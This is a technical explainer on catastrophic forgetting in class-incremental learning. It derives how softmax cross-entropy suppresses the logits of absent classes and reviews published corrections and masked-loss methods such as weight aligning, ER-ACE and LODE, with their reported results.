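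## How softmax cross-entropy lowers the scores of absent classes

When a network that has learned cats and dogs is then trained only on pictures of foxes, softmax cross-entropy still changes the output weights for cats and dogs at every step. The formula for the loss shows that these changes lower the scores the network gives to cats and dogs.

### The gradient at the output layer

In terms of the logits, the loss for one example is $\log\sum_c e^{z_c} - z_y$. If the logit $z_k$ rises slightly, the first term rises at the rate $e^{z_k}/\sum_c e^{z_c}$, which is simply $p_k$, the probability of class $k$. The second term contains only the correct class's logit, and there it contributes a slope of −1. So

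$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Since $z_k$ is the dot product of the class's weight vector $w_k$ and the representation $h$, the gradient for the weight vector is $(p_k - y_k)\,h$. One step of gradient descent replaces $w_k$ with

$$w_k' = w_k - \eta\,(p_k - y_k)\,h$$

For the correct class, $p_k - y_k$ is negative, so the step adds a multiple of $h$ to the weight vector and raises the logit. For every other class, the step subtracts a multiple of $h$ and lowers the logit. When a network trains on a mixture of classes, each class is sometimes correct, so the rises and falls in its logit can balance. An absent class is never correct, so every step lowers its logit on the current picture.

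The step also changes the logits for other pictures. If an old picture has the representation $h'$, its logit for class $k$ moves by

$$-\eta\,(p_k - y_k)\,h\cdot h'$$

This is the simplest form of the previous section's kernel formula, which multiplies the overlap between two inputs, $h\cdot h'$, by the error on the new one. Many networks apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative activations with zero, just before the output layer. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) note in *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning* that the entries of the representation are then never negative, so $h\cdot h'$ cannot be negative either. As long as the body of the network stays fixed, training on new classes can therefore only lower an absent class's logit or leave it unchanged, whatever the input.

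Output layers often add a bias to each class's logit, and this number is the same for every input. Its gradient is $p_k - y_k$, without the factor $h$, so when an absent class's bias falls, the class's logit drops equally on all pictures, including those that look nothing like the new ones.

### One fox picture

Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs has just gained a fox class, and it gives its first fox picture logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. The learning rate is 0.1 and $h$ has length 1. The table shows how one step affects the fox picture and an old cat picture whose representation has a dot product of 0.8 with $h$.

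| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit on the fox picture | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Change in logit, fox picture | −0.067 | −0.024 | +0.091 |
| Change in logit, old cat picture | −0.053 | −0.020 | +0.073 |

The changes in each row add up to zero because the probabilities sum to one. The scores for cat and dog fall by a combined amount equal to the rise in the score for fox, and the score for cat falls more than the score for dog because cat had the higher probability.

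On the old cat picture, the cat logit's lead over the fox logit shrinks by 0.126, with 0.053 coming from the fall in the cat logit and 0.073 from the rise in the fox logit. If the fall were spread across a hundred old classes, any one of their logits would usually drop much less, but the fox logit would rise just as fast if fox started at the same probability.

Training then continues on the same fox picture, with the body of the network fixed, until the probability of fox reaches 0.99. The cat logit on the fox picture falls by about 2.7 in total and the dog logit by 1.8, while the fox logit rises by 4.5. The logits on the old cat picture change by 0.8 times these amounts. If they were 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, they are now about 1.8, −0.5 and 3.6, so the network misclassifies the cat as a fox. This error required both the fall in the cat logit and the rise in the fox logit. With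 only the fall, cat would still have beaten fox by 1.8 to 0, and with only the rise, by 4 to 3.6.

A network can misclassify pictures of old classes as new ones even if the old classes' weights never change. *CIFNet* (2025) describes a training method that leaves the output weights of earlier classes untouched. The output units for new classes still responded strongly to pictures of old classes, because they had been trained only on current data and so training had never lowered their scores on the old pictures. *CIFNet* treats this as a bias distinct from catastrophic forgetting, and corrects it by including some old examples when it fits the new units.

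### How the push fades

In plain gradient descent, the push on an absent class is proportional to its probability, so it weakens as that probability falls. By the end of the fox example, the probability of cat on the fox picture is about 0.005, and one more step lowers the cat logit by only 0.0005, compared with 0.067 at the start. The push on the fox logit fades too, because it is always equal in size to the combined push on the others. Most of the damage therefore comes early, although a new picture that still looks somewhat like a cat causes more.

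Common additions to gradient descent weaken this protection. Adam, a variant of gradient descent, divides each step by a running average of the size of recent gradients, so its steps shrink less than the gradients do. Weight decay multiplies every weight by slightly less than one at each step, so it keeps shrinking an absent class's weights after the gradient has almost vanished.

If each class has a bias term, the average loss can be at its minimum only when the network's average probability for each class equals that class's share of the training data. An absent class has a share of zero, so training pushes its probability toward zero. This fits the current data correctly. For example, a network training only on pictures of foxes is right to give cats a very low probability, but this causes errors when the test includes cats again.

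The example leaves out changes in the body. The gradient for the representation is $\sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,w_k$, so a training step also moves a new picture's representation away from the old classes' weight vectors and towards the new class's. All pictures pass through the same body, so the representations of old pictures also change, in ways that the output layer's gradient alone does not show.

### What the plain classifier predicts

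Li, Du and colleagues (2020) argue in *Energy-Based Models for Continual Learning* that the softmax causes forgetting in class-incremental learning by suppressing the old classes too heavily when they are missing from the new data. For their baseline, a plain softmax classifier with no protection against forgetting, they quote a final accuracy of 19.90 per cent on Split MNIST from van de Ven and Tolias. This is about what it would score by classifying only the last pair of digits correctly. Li and colleagues also plotted the classifier's predictions on test images from all the pairs seen so far. After training on the first pair, its predictions were split roughly evenly between the two digits, and after each later pair it predicted only the two newest.

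The plain classifier did equally badly on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, no matter how Li and colleagues divided the dataset into tasks.

| Number of tasks | Classes per task | Final accuracy | Most that the last task alone could give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 14.74% | 20% |
| 10 | 10 | 8.18% | 10% |
| 20 | 5 | 4.46% | 5% |
| 50 | 2 | 1.91% | 2% |

If all the correct answers came from the last task, accuracy on that task would be 74 per cent with 20 classes per task and about 96 per cent with two. This is the pattern to expect from a classifier that learns each task well and then chooses only among that task's classes, since choosing between two classes is easier than choosing among 20.

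Changing the data gradually made little difference. When the frequency of each class rose and fell smoothly instead of switching at once, the plain classifier reached 24.03 per cent on Split MNIST and 9.85 per cent on CIFAR-100. It did retain something from earlier tasks on permuted MNIST, where each of ten tasks scrambles the pixels differently and has its own ten classes. It scored 17.26 per cent there, whereas a classifier that knew only the last task could have scored at most 10 per cent.

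These scores show that predictions shift to the newest classes. They don't show whether the old logits fall or the new ones rise, or whether the representation has deteriorated. To find out, researchers have examined the output weights and tried to repair them.

### Larger weights for newer classes

Recency bias is the tendency to assign inputs of every kind to the classes learned last. Most studies of it mix a few stored old images into the new training data, so the old classes are rare rather than absent. The gradient works in the same way, except that it now occasionally raises each old class's score.

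Zhao and colleagues trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-100 in five steps of 20 classes, with 2,000 stored images. By the last step, the network had about 25 images for each of the 80 old classes and 500 for each new one. The weight vectors of all the classes were roughly equal in length after the first step, but after every later step the new classes had much longer vectors than the old ones. Longer vectors tend to give larger logits, which favours the new classes.

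The gradient helps explain this difference, because subtracting a small multiple of $h$ from $w_k$ shortens the vector if the class's logit on that picture is positive and lengthens it if the logit is negative. The cat vector in the fox example therefore shrinks at first, while the fox vector grows. But a class whose logit has been pushed far below zero by training can have a long vector and still never be predicted, so length is an imperfect measure of bias. Zhao and colleagues noticed the same problem, and when they kept all the output weights positive during training, length tracked the logits better and their correction worked better.

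The bias terms can also favor new classes. *Continual Learning in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (2021), a benchmark study, found larger biases on average for new classes than for old ones. In Zhao and colleagues' image experiments, however, including bias terms changed accuracy only slightly. *DATS* (2025) reports that model confidence is also markedly higher on the most recent task than on earlier ones.

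The current mixture of data does not explain all of the bias. Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Temporal Imbalance of Positive and Negative Supervision in Class-Incremental Learning*, compared old classes that had the same number of stored images in the final task. The network recognised fewer images of the classes it had learned earlier (lower recall), but was more often right when it predicted one of those classes (higher precision). A lowered logit would produce this pattern, because only the clearest examples of a class would still give it the highest score.

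Ma and Zhu model this by giving each class a running score. An example of the class adds to the score, an example of any other class subtracts from it, and older examples count for less:

$$Q_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\lambda^{N-n}\,a_k[n]$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps so far, $a_k[n]$ is +1 if the example at step $n$ belongs to class $k$ and −1 if not, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. If a network trains on two cats and then two foxes, with $\lambda = 0.5$, cat ends with a score of −0.56 and fox with +0.56. Ma and Zhu prove that when two classes have the same number of examples, the class whose examples came earlier never has the higher score.

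In Ma and Zhu's experiments, the score correlated with precision and recall as expected. This correlation does not prove that the output layer is responsible, because the body of the network has also had more time to change since learning the earlier classes. Ma and Zhu argue that the order of the data biases all the network's weights, and they object to corrections that adjust only the last layer.

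### Correcting the scores after training

If recency bias lies mainly in the output layer, a simple adjustment after training should undo much of the forgetting. In the fox example, subtracting 2 from every fox logit would be enough. The old cat picture would then score 1.8 for cat and 1.6 for fox, and the fox picture would still score about 2.5 for fox and below zero for the other classes.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, made an adjustment of this kind with two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, shared by all the new classes. They replaced each new class's logit $z$ with $\alpha z + \beta$ and left the old classes' logits unchanged. They chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with the rest of the network frozen, using images they had set aside, which were a tenth of the stored images and equally many images per class from the new classes.

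Wu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 in five steps with 2,000 stored images, much as Zhao and colleagues did. Training with cross-entropy alone gave a final accuracy of 39.83 per cent. Adding distillation, an extra loss that keeps the network's relative scores for old classes close to those of its earlier version, gave 40.34 per cent. The two-number correction then raised accuracy to 56.69 per cent. Retraining the whole output layer instead, on all the data including the old images that had not been stored, gave 60.93 per cent. The two-number correction therefore gave about four fifths of the improvement over distillation that retraining the whole layer did.

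Zhao and colleagues' correction, weight aligning, multiplies the weight vectors of all the new classes by one factor, the average length of the old vectors divided by the average length of the new ones. It needs no images. It raised final accuracy from 43.3 to 50.8 per cent after training with cross-entropy alone, and from 42.9 to 59.2 per cent after training with both cross-entropy and distillation. A network trained on all the data together reached 70.1 per cent.

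Distillation alone did not visibly improve the final score, but it more than doubled the benefit of weight aligning. The distillation loss compares only the old classes with one another, so it preserves the difference between the cat and dog logits but does not prevent the fox logit from exceeding both. Once weight aligning has lowered the fox logit, the preserved difference can affect the prediction.

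Keeping all the weight vectors the same length throughout training worked much less well, giving 46.0 per cent with distillation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if the output weights cannot adapt freely to the new data, more of the bias ends up in the rest of the network, where it is harder to correct. If so, the unequal lengths are partly an effect of whatever causes the bias, and preventing them does not remove that cause.

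Another correction divides each class's probability by its share of the training data. Belouadah, Popescu and Kanellos (2020) tested it in *A Comprehensive Study of Class Incremental Learning Algorithms for Visual Tasks* on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, which they split into ten stages. It raised accuracy from 65.9 to 78.3 per cent when they stored 0.5 per cent of the images, and by less, from 79.4 to 84.3 per cent, when they stored 2 per cent. These figures are averages over the stages after the first, and they measure top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. The correction had the best overall score of all the methods they tried when they chose the stored images to match each class's average features, but three more elaborate methods beat it when they chose the images at random. It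 cannot help a class that is absent from the training data, because that class's share is zero.

### Restoring the old output weights

In *Initial Classifier Weights Replay for Memoryless Class Incremental Learning* (2020), Belouadah, Popescu and Kanellos proposed keeping old weights when no old images are available. They save each class's output weights when the network first trains on that class's full data. After later training, they restore the saved weights, although the rest of the network has changed since then.

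In their comparative study, the method raised top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, learned in ten stages, from 20.6 to 61.0 per cent, against 92.3 per cent for a network trained on all the classes together. On a collection of faces, accuracy rose from 21.3 to 90.9 per cent, close to the 99.2 per cent of joint training. Weights learned many steps earlier could still be used to recognise the old faces from their current representations, so the layers that produced those representations were still usable. The method recovered less accuracy when there were more stages. With ImageNet split into 50 stages, accuracy rose only from 7.1 to 23.8 per cent.

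Top-5 accuracy overstates how well this repair works, though. In Belouadah and colleagues' results, a version that rescales the weight vectors to comparable lengths reached 51.6 per cent top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, but its first choice was right for only 5 to 17 per cent of the pictures of old classes, depending on the stage. After the first new batch of classes, it assigned 94 per cent of the old pictures to new classes. Restoring the old weights reverses the fall in the old logits but leaves the new ones too high, as in the fox example.

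### How much of the forgetting is output bias

A rough estimate comes from measuring how much repairing the final layers closes the performance gap between a sequentially trained network and one trained on all the data.

| Experiment | Before repair | After repair | All data at once | Part of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, cross-entropy alone | 43.3 | 50.8 | 70.1 | 28% |
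| Zhao and colleagues, with distillation | 42.9 | 59.2 | 70.1 | 60% |
| Belouadah and colleagues, ImageNet | 20.6 | 61.0 | 92.3 | 56% |
| Belouadah and colleagues, faces | 21.3 | 90.9 | 99.2 | 89% |

The rows use different measures of accuracy and different repairs, so the percentages are only loosely comparable. They still show that no single answer holds for all networks and datasets.

Counting the errors that go to new classes would give a much higher estimate. In the cross-entropy run of Zhao and colleagues, the network misclassified 5,360 of the 8,000 test pictures of old classes and assigned 4,027 of those, or three quarters, to new classes. But weight aligning raised accuracy on the full test of 10,000 pictures by only 7.5 points, a net gain of about 750 correct answers. Either the single scaling factor was too crude or most of the pictures assigned to new classes would otherwise have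 gone to the wrong old class. The larger gain with distillation suggests that the second explanation accounts for a good part of the gap.

Some of the remaining loss comes from features that the network never learned. In *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation*, Kalb and Beyerer (2022) trained a network to label every pixel of an image, first with 15 kinds of object and then with five more. The images in the second stage contained none of the first 15. The network scored 7.8 per cent on a measure of how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. Retraining the decoder, the last few layers of the network, on all the classes raised the score to 22.0 per cent. The same procedure gave 54.6 per cent for a network that had learned all the classes together.

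The network tended to mislabel old objects as new classes they resembled, such as buses, cars and boats as trains, and cows and horses as sheep. This fits the output-layer formula. Similar representations have a large dot product, so raising the new class's score for its own examples also raises it by most of that amount for similar objects. But these classes remained hard to tell apart even after Kalb and Beyerer retrained the decoder. The network had never trained on buses and trains together, so training never pushed its earlier layers to develop features that separate them.

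Deng, Ma and colleagues (2026) offer a cleaner way to separate the two kinds of loss in *What Must Replay Preserve?* After training, they add the same number to the logit of every class in the last task, chosen so that the average probability of those classes on held-out images matches their true share. This offset can move an image's prediction between the last task and the earlier ones, but it cannot change the ranking of classes within either group. A difference in accuracy that disappears after the offset was therefore correctable recency bias.

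Deng and colleagues tested DER++, a method that stores old images with the logits the network gave them at the time, and later trains the network to reproduce those logits. The output layer has units for all 100 classes from the start, so the stored logits include values for classes the network had not yet learned. When Deng and colleagues stopped matching those values as the classes arrived, final accuracy on ten-task CIFAR-100 fell from 37.6 to 22.5 per cent. Replacing them all with the constant −2 instead lowered accuracy by less than half a point. The stored values evidently held little useful information, and matching them helped mainly by keeping the new classes' logits low on old images.

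In a new set of runs, removing the matching lowered performance by 14.9 points before the offset and by only 1.8 after it. When Deng and colleagues instead swapped the stored logits among old classes of the same task, leaving the correct class's logit in place, performance fell by 4.3 points before the offset and 4.0 after it. The swap had damaged the network's ability to tell the old classes apart, which no shift of the last task's logits can restore.

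These shares may not carry over to the large pretrained models now in common use. Deng and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, and Kalb and Beyerer avoided pretrained networks because pretraining is known to make networks more resistant to forgetting. But pretraining does not always prevent recency bias. Li and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier started with convolutional layers pretrained on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy was still no higher than it could have achieved by classifying only the last task correctly.

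The offset also changes the ranking of methods. Deng and colleagues compared ordinary replay, which mixes stored images into the new data, with ER-ACE, a form of replay that changes how new and stored examples enter the loss. ER-ACE led ordinary replay by 12.8 points before the offset and by 0.3 after it. DER and DER++, which match stored logits, still led by 4.8 and 5.7 points after the offset. So nearly all of ER-ACE's advantage in this test came from reducing a bias that a single number, applied after training, could have removed.

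## Limiting which classes compete in the loss

If cross-entropy causes forgetting by lowering the scores of absent classes, then leaving those classes out of the loss should prevent much of it. The sum in the softmax denominator normally runs over every class, but it can run over a smaller set $C$ instead:

$$L_C = -\log\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{c\in C} e^{z_c}}$$

Masking limits the loss to a set of classes $C$. The gradient for each logit in $C$ is still $p_k - y_k$, with the probabilities calculated over $C$ alone, and the gradient for every other logit is zero. If a network trained on cats and dogs is then trained on foxes and wolves, with only those two new classes in $C$, plain gradient descent leaves the output weights for cat and dog unchanged. All four classes compete again at test time.

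Masking also keeps the new classes' logits from all rising together. The values of $p_k - y_k$ inside $C$ add up to zero, so each step subtracts from the wolf vector whatever it adds to the fox vector, and their sum never changes. If that sum starts near zero, the average of the fox and wolf logits stays near zero on every picture. With the full softmax, both could rise while cat and dog fell. But masking doesn't stop one new logit from being too high on a picture of a cat, or the body of the network from changing.

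### The energy-based objective

Li and colleagues arrived at a loss of this kind through energy-based models. Such a model gives every pair of an input $x$ and a label $y$ a number called the energy, $E(x,y)$, which should be low when the two belong together. The model predicts the label with the lowest energy. Energies turn into probabilities as follows:

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{-E(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{-E(x,y')}}$$

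This is the softmax with $-E$ as the logit. Minimising $-\log p(y\mid x)$ therefore gives cross-entropy in a different notation:

$$L = E(x,y) + \log\sum_{y'} e^{-E(x,y')}$$

The first term lowers the energy of the correct label. The second raises the energies of all labels, including those of absent classes, so the old problem remains. Li and colleagues replaced the second term with a single sample. For each training example they draw one wrong label $y^-$ at random from the classes in the current batch, and minimise

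$$L = E(x,y) - E(x,y^-)$$

Each training step lowers the energy of the correct label and raises the energy of one other label sampled from the current classes, so absent classes are never sampled. As written, this loss pushes the two energies apart equally hard however well the network already separates the labels, whereas the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the separation improves.

Li and colleagues also changed the network. A plain classifier computes all its logits from one representation. Their energy network takes the label as a second input and uses it to scale the features or switch some of them off, so each class relies on different features. The CIFAR-100 version assigns each class its own random subset of units to switch off in the last two hidden layers.

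The new network might have reduced forgetting by itself, so Li and colleagues used the same network throughout and varied only which wrong labels the loss included. They split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes each.

| Wrong labels in the loss | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| All classes seen so far | 8.07% |
| All classes in the current batch | 29.03% |
| One class drawn from the current batch | 30.28% |

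With all the seen classes in the loss, the energy network did no better than the plain softmax classifier, which scored 8.18 per cent. Restricting the loss to the classes in the batch added 21 points. This is the clearest evidence that competition from classes absent from the batch causes forgetting, because the network, the data and the order of the tasks were the same in every comparison. Restricting the loss further, from all the batch's classes to a single one, added little more. The best version still misclassified about seven in ten pictures.

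### When masking alone does nothing

Li and colleagues then tried the idea on ordinary classifiers, calculating the softmax over only the classes in each batch. Some of these classifiers also used elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. As on Split MNIST, a network that can classify only images from the last of the five CIFAR-10 tasks scores at most about 20 per cent.

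| | Split MNIST, full softmax | Split MNIST, masked | CIFAR-10, full softmax | CIFAR-10, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 19.90% | 44.98% | 19.06% | 19.22% |
| Classifier with EWC | 20.01% | 50.68% | 18.99% | 36.51% |

On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that neither masking the loss nor elastic weight consolidation (EWC) alone improved the plain classifier's accuracy, but using both nearly doubled it. Two other weight penalties showed the same pattern, with accuracy rising from about 19 per cent to 36.16 and 35.12 per cent with masking.

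On CIFAR-10, neither masking alone nor EWC with the full softmax improved accuracy, but combining masking with EWC did. Apparently, competition between classes in the loss and changes to important weights were each enough to ruin accuracy. Masking already protects the old classes' output weights, which suggests that EWC helped by limiting changes to the layers before the output. On Split MNIST, masking raised accuracy by 25 points without any weight penalty, so the relative importance of the two problems depends on the data and the network.

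The accuracy of energy networks also depended on where the label acted, even when the loss stayed the same. With the one-sample loss on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 38.84 per cent when the label acted on the last hidden layer, about 18 to 20 per cent when it acted in the middle of the network, and 13.69 per cent when it acted on the input image. Li and colleagues found that an energy network could memorise far more randomly labelled images than a classifier with a similar number of parameters, so extra capacity may explain part of the energy network's advantage.

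Another of their measurements suggests that a loss should not be judged by its immediate effect. They estimated how much one training step on a new CIFAR-10 task would raise the loss on an old one. Masking cut this figure from 1.104 to 0.043 for the plain classifier, yet its final accuracy hardly changed. The comparison is rough because they scaled the figures separately for each method, but a small effect per step can also add up over the 2,000 steps of each task.

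### Stored examples narrow the gap

Replay supplies examples of classes absent from the current training data. Li and colleagues compared the plain classifier with the energy network, first without replay and then with 1,000 stored images (2,000 for CIFAR-100).

| | Plain, no replay | Energy, no replay | Plain, replay | Energy, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 19.90% | 53.12% | 90.65% | 91.13% |
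| Permuted MNIST | 17.26% | 87.58% | 93.70% | 94.59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.06% | 38.84% | 42.07% | 44.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.18% | 30.28% | 28.57% | 34.07% |

Replay reduced the energy network's lead from 20–70 points to 0.5–5.5 points. The comparison changes both the network and the loss, so the loss may account for only part of the remaining lead. On CIFAR-100, though, the energy network with no stored images still beat the plain classifier with 2,000. When replay is used, a better loss helps more if the store holds few images per class.

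### Different competitors for new and stored images

Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues (2022), in *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning*, studied replay with small stores of earlier images. Their networks received each new image once, in batches of ten, and trained on each batch together with ten stored images.

One explanation is that much of the damage happens just after a new class appears. A network that has learned cats and dogs puts their representations in two separate clusters. When it first sees foxes, their representations fall near and between those clusters. The network gives many of the fox pictures a high probability of being a cat or dog, which produces a large gradient. The next few training steps push the cat and dog weight vectors away from the fox representations and also change the earlier layers, before the network has learned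 to distinguish foxes. A large store of old images lets the network recover later, but a small one may not.

Their remedy, asymmetric cross-entropy (ER-ACE), uses a different set of competitors for each kind of image:

$$L = L_{C_{\text{new}}}(\text{incoming images}) + L_{C_{\text{all}}}(\text{stored images})$$

Here $C_{\text{new}}$ contains the classes in the incoming batch and $C_{\text{all}}$ contains every class seen so far. In the loss for a new fox picture, the fox class competes only with the other incoming classes. The network learns to tell foxes from cats through the stored images, which soon include some foxes. Limiting the classes in this way adds no computation.

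Caccia and colleagues also built ER-AML, a metric-learning variant that helps separate the effect of the competing classes from that of cross-entropy. For incoming images, it replaces cross-entropy with the supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together representations of the same class and pushes apart those of different classes. The images pushed away, called negatives, can come from all classes or only from the incoming ones. The table shows results on Split CIFAR-10 with room for about 20 stored images per class.

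| Training | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replay | 26.7% | 47.1 points |
| ER-AML, negatives from all classes | 28.5% | 56.7 points |
| ER-AML, negatives from incoming classes only | 41.9% | 33.6 points |

When the old classes served as negatives, a contrastive loss did about as badly as softmax cross-entropy, so the problem here isn't specific to softmax cross-entropy. Removing the old classes as negatives raised accuracy by 13 points.

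The evidence that the gain comes from steadier representations is weaker. In Caccia and colleagues' plots, the representations of stored images moved suddenly at task boundaries, but much less when negatives came only from incoming data. However, in a version of ER-AML with another metric loss, the average movement during the second task was 0.025 with incoming negatives, against 0.030 and 0.032 in the two comparison runs, and the error ranges overlapped. In Deng and colleagues' later test, a single offset to the last task's logits removed nearly all of ER-ACE's lead over ordinary replay. An offset can't repair damaged representations, so in that test ordinary replay must have either avoided lasting damage or repaired it by the end.

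The size of the gain also depends on how well the baseline uses its stored images. With about 20 images per class, ER-ACE scored 42.6 per cent and ordinary replay 26.7. When Caccia and colleagues trained both methods on randomly altered copies of the images, a standard way to keep a network from memorising a small dataset, ER-ACE scored 43.4 per cent and ordinary replay 40.3. With only five images per class, also randomly altered, ER-ACE still led by nearly seven points. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, with about 100 images per class, ER-ACE scored 25.8 per cent and ordinary replay 19.8.

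### Weighting the two jobs of the loss

ER-ACE removes old classes from the loss on new images completely. Liang and Li (2023), in *Loss Decoupling for Task-Agnostic Continual Learning*, kept them at a reduced weight. They start from the fact that cross-entropy on a new image splits exactly into two terms:

$$-\log p_y = -\log\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{c\in\text{new}} e^{z_c}} \;-\; \log\frac{\sum_{c\in\text{new}} e^{z_c}}{\sum_{c\in\text{all}} e^{z_c}}$$

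The first term, the masked loss, teaches the network to tell the new classes apart, and the second teaches it to tell new classes from old ones. Suppose a fox picture has logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog, and 0 for both fox and wolf. The full loss is 2.49, of which 0.69 comes from the choice between fox and wolf and 1.80 from the choice between new and old. Liang and Li found that the new-versus-old term was also the larger one in real networks about to start their second task.

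Each term was removed in turn to see which did more harm. In a CIFAR-100 experiment with PASS, a method that stores no old images, accuracy on the first 20 classes started at 87.40 per cent.

| Term removed from the new-task loss | First-task accuracy after task 2 | After task 3 | After task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among new classes | 54.28% | 56.18% | 43.92% |
| Choice between new and old | 82.38% | 63.27% | 48.50% |

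The network lost only five points of accuracy while learning the second task without the new-versus-old term, but lost 33 with only that term. The advantage had shrunk to less than five points by the end of the fifth task, so removing the term mostly delayed the loss of accuracy in this experiment. Some of the decline was to be expected, because by then the network had to choose among 100 classes instead of 20.

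Liang and Li's method, loss decoupling (LODE), gives a constant weight to the loss term for distinguishing new classes from each other. The weight of the term for distinguishing new classes from old ones is proportional to the number of new classes divided by the number of old ones. In one of their CIFAR-100 runs, the constant weight was 1, while the new-versus-old weight fell from 0.1 in the second task to 0.025 in the fifth.

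With 500 stored images on CIFAR-100, ordinary replay scored 27.69 per cent, ER-ACE 40.67 and replay with LODE 41.52. Nearly all the improvement over ordinary replay therefore came from weakening the new-versus-old term, and keeping a little of that term made hardly any difference. With 5,120 stored images on CIFAR-10, all three methods scored between 83 and 84 per cent.

The weights mattered more when Liang and Li combined LODE with DER++, which stores old logits along with old images. Adding LODE raised DER++'s accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 42.08 to 46.31 per cent, but swapping the two weights lowered it to 40.79. They also report that setting the new-versus-old weight to zero worked noticeably worse than a small positive value. In their tests with ordinary replay, removing either term reduced accuracy on each new task as the network learned it.

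### Classes that never meet

A masked loss does not determine how the logits of new classes compare with those of old ones. Adding 10 to both the fox and the wolf logits on every picture would leave the loss unchanged, but the network would then classify nearly every cat as a fox or a wolf at test time. Training on new images alone never corrects this error, so the network needs some other source of information about how foxes differ from cats.

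An earlier method, SS-IL, masks the loss on stored images as well as on incoming ones, so no term in its classification loss compares an old class with a new one. Caccia and colleagues showed that, without that comparison, SS-IL identified images from the current task in Split CIFAR-10 less often than random guessing would. ER-ACE learned the current task more slowly than ordinary replay but reached reasonable accuracy. SS-IL did protect the old classes, and not only by correcting an imbalance in the data. When Caccia and colleagues replayed enough stored images to balance old and new classes exactly, SS-IL still scored 30.3 per cent against 21.0 for ordinary replay, with about 20 images stored per class. With 100 per class, the scores were 39.1 and 37.8.

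If a batch contains only one class, masking removes the training signal, because the softmax over one class always gives a probability of one, which makes the loss zero. Li and colleagues' objective also provides no signal in this case, because there is no wrong label to sample. Without stored images, a network trained on one class at a time would therefore learn nothing with either method.

When Caccia and colleagues tested ER-ACE on a stream that presented one class after another, the incoming images contributed nothing to its loss, so it learned only from stored images. It still scored 32.8 per cent, against 23.1 for ordinary replay. In this extreme case, waiting to train on new images until they were replayed worked better than training on them straight away.

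Letting classes overlap in time should help a masked loss for the same reason. Batches can then mix classes that would otherwise belong to different tasks, so the loss can compare them. When Li and colleagues replaced sharp task boundaries with a gradual change in class frequencies, their energy network's accuracy rose from 53.12 to 81.78 per cent on Split MNIST and from 38.84 to 49.47 per cent on CIFAR-10. They did not test whether this mixing caused the improvement.

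The body of the network may also miss features that it could learn only by comparing classes, as happened with buses and trains in Kalb and Beyerer's experiment. In *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much a network gains from seeing data together, apart from what it loses by forgetting. They divided the CIFAR-100 training images at random into four equal chunks, so every chunk contained every class. They trained a network on the chunks in turn and saved a frozen copy of the body after each one. They then joined the representations from all four copies and trained a linear probe on them, using all the data. Because the copies were frozen, nothing they had learned could be lost.

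| Training of the body | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| One chunk at a time, final network only | 64.64% |
| One chunk at a time, all four saved copies | 70.39% |
| All chunks seen so far, at every stage | 74.29% |

Keeping every saved copy of the network recovered about six points of accuracy, but a gap of four points remained. Hess and colleagues attribute this gap to the lack of co-observation, meaning the network never trained on all the data together. Compressing the joint representation to its original size changed accuracy by only 0.14 points, so its extra length was not a factor. Saved copies can't reproduce everything an ideal learner would gain by building on its earlier knowledge, but using copies of networks that forgot less because they were trained with distillation did not close the gap.

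Replay can restore some of this benefit. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the saved copies reached 80.55 per cent and training on all chunks so far reached 82.75. Replay with 30 per cent of each earlier chunk reached 81.27, which closed about a third of the gap. Distillation, which uses no old images, reached 79.93.

These chunks contained every class, and Hess and colleagues did not test masked losses. Splitting the data by class probably does more harm, because cats and foxes then never appear in the same chunk. Masking isn't the original cause, however, since a network trained only on foxes with a full softmax also has no cat pictures to compare them with.

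Some recent methods keep the mask but use separate loss terms to restore the comparison between old and new classes. *Learning to Curate What You Generate for Generalizable Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) describes one for learning new classes from a handful of images, which masks old classes in the cross-entropy loss and adds two terms. The first penalises the network when an old class's logit on a new image comes close to the correct class's logit. The second uses synthetic examples of old classes and discourages the network from assigning them to new classes.

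### Masking with a pretrained body

Most of these experiments trained networks from scratch. Many newer methods start from a large pretrained vision transformer, freeze it, and train only the output layer and some prompts, which are small sets of extra input vectors. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning*, argue that masking out classes that are not present is ineffective in networks trained from scratch but works well when freezing the pretrained network keeps the representation stable. This fits the CIFAR-10 result of Li and colleagues, where masking helped only when combined with a penalty on weight changes. However, ER-ACE shows that masking can also help a network trained from scratch if it has stored images to train on.

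In *FlyPrompt*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested different masks on six methods of this kind, including their own. The data arrived in a single pass without replay, and some classes returned in later sessions. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-100.

| Method | All classes compete | Classes seen so far | Classes in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 56.1% | 53.4% | 79.1% |
| DualPrompt | 62.0% | 57.7% | 76.6% |
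| CODA-Prompt | 58.4% | 56.8% | 80.9% |
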